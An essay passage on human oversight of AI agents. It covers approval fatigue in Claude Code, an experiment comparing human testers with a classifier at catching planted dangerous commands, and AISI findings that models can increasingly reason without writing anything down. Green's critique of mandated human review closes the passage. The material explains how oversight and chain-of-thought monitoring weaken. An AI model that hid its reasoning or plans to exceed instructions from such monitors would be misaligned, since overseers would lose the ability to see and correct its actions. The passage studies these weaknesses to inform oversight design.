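An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, and its supervisor may have to approve each one. Until recently, Claude Code, which writes and runs computer programs, asked for approval by default before running commands or changing files. In *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026), Anthropic reported that users approved 93 percent of these requests and warned of "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Vonk (2026) reported in *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code* that the figure was 97 percent by August.

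A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because if 97 percent of requests are harmless, a perfect supervisor approves 97 percent. Planting a request that people should refuse is more informative.

Anthropic tested whether 1,053 paid testers would stop a dangerous command during a programming session, as the Chinese business site 华尔街见闻 reported in *Claude Code倒计时5天默认自动模式，多花的钱A社自己掏*. Partway through the session, the experimenters replaced the text of one request with an obviously dangerous command that would not actually run. The testers stopped 13.6 percent of these commands overall, about 17 percent early in a session and only about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. A classifier, a second AI model that checks each action, stopped 89 percent.

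The testers would have added little as a second check on the classifier. They stopped only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that it let through, while it stopped 800 that they had approved.

People may be more careful with their own files than paid testers were in an artificial setting. To know which check is better overall, we would also need to know how often each blocks harmless commands. Anthropic has an interest in the result, since it sells the agent. But the fall from 17 to 5 percent is hard to explain without fatigue or habit, and asking people to approve more actions would probably make it worse.

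Anthropic also had a model rate real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3 percent included a seriously harmful action that the user had not clearly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent of those with the classifier. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose the mode themselves and may have used manual approval for different work.

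People seem to pay more attention to plans than to individual commands. When Claude presented a plan for a whole task, users rejected it 39 percent of the time. A plan is one thing to read, and it concerns what users want, which they know better than the agent does. Many rejections may just reflect a change of mind. Even so, reviewing a plan is much closer to how Little's managers worked with a model than approving commands one by one.

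In a February 2026 study by Anthropic, summarised by jc-aiwiki, experienced users checked fewer of an agent's steps in advance than new users did, but stepped in more often while it was working. The share of sessions in which users let the agent act without approval rose from 20 percent among new users to over 40 percent among the most experienced, and the rate of interruptions rose from 5 to about 9 percent. The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026) points out that part of the change may come from people learning to alter the settings, because manual approval was then the default.

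That default changed in August. New sessions on most individual and team plans now start in auto mode, where the classifier reviews actions in the user's place (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*). The user still sets the task and can interrupt, but now mostly controls the policy rather than each decision.

Reading all the output afterwards isn't a realistic alternative. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August the company's interactive agents worked six hours for every hour its employees worked. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Employees have responded with tools that show them what the agents are doing, so what they notice depends on what those tools select, as it did for the managers who relied on CoverStory.

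### Reading a model's reasoning

Many AI models write out intermediate steps before they answer or act. A supervisor, or a model working for him, can read these steps and may notice a mistaken assumption before it causes harm. This written reasoning is the closest thing these models have to the explanations Little's managers could demand.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests how far supervisors can rely on monitoring. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well we can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it works as intended. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) warned that several of the properties that make systems monitorable are weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a technical report by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026),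 adds that some are weakening faster than AISI had expected.

One reason is that models can solve harder problems without writing anything down. AISI measured this with mathematics problems, rating each by how long a strong student would need. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技, reports that the hardest problems earlier models could solve this way would take such a student about 6 minutes, while the hardest that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can solve would take about 40 minutes.

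These figures don't measure how often supervisors are misled, because a model that can do more without writing may still write useful reasoning. A supervisor who finds a mistake or a plan to exceed instructions in that reasoning still has good grounds to step in, but finding nothing suspicious is less reassuring than it used to be, because the model may have done more of the work without writing it down. Most of the analysts' justifications had the same weakness, since they left out the agent that had influenced them.

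Models will probably keep getting harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they grow more capable. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concludes this from indirect measures. AISI still finds monitoring useful. A supervisor should therefore keep reading the reasoning where it is available, but rely more on limits to what the system may do and checks of what it has done.

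### Green's objection to required oversight

If people often supervise badly, a law that requires human supervision may do harm. Ben Green, a public-policy researcher at the University of Michigan, argued this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), after reviewing 41 such policies. He argued that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require, so he concluded that the policies legitimise flawed systems, because an agency can answer any criticism by pointing to the official who makes the final decision. The official then takes the blame for errors they had little chance of catching, while the agency and the company that sold the system escape it.

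Suppose a welfare office buys a system that wrongly rejects 10 percent of claims, and an official checks each result. If he catches one wrongful rejection in seven, roughly the rate at which the testers caught dangerous commands, more than 8 percent of claims are still wrongly rejected. Without his check, the office might not have been allowed to use the system. In that case, the check has made claimants worse off, even though the official corrects some errors and introduces none.

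One reply is that officials supervise badly because employers give them poor conditions. Lehner's example partly supports this. A user who can partly tell good advice from bad gains a lot from having enough time, but a user who cannot tell them apart gains too little to justify his involvement. Training therefore has to teach people where the system fails, which a general warning about automation bias is unlikely to do. Authority also matters, because an official who must justify every override in writing but not approvals has a reason to approve.

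Green proposes an institutional remedy. Before adopting a system, an agency would have to justify using any algorithm for that decision and show evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the case. This puts the burden of proof on the agency instead of the official. The review could also conclude that no system should make the decision, which a human check on each case can't do.

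Reviewers who conduct a prior review can't know the circumstances of each future claimant, and they may share the agency's enthusiasm. Someone still has to hear appeals. Green's argument doesn't rule out better training or more time, though, and an agency that believes these would help can test them. It could insert claims with known errors into the official's normal work, then count how many errors he catches and how many correct results he overturns. If he caught only 14 of 100 planted errors, the agency would know that his review offers claimants little protection.
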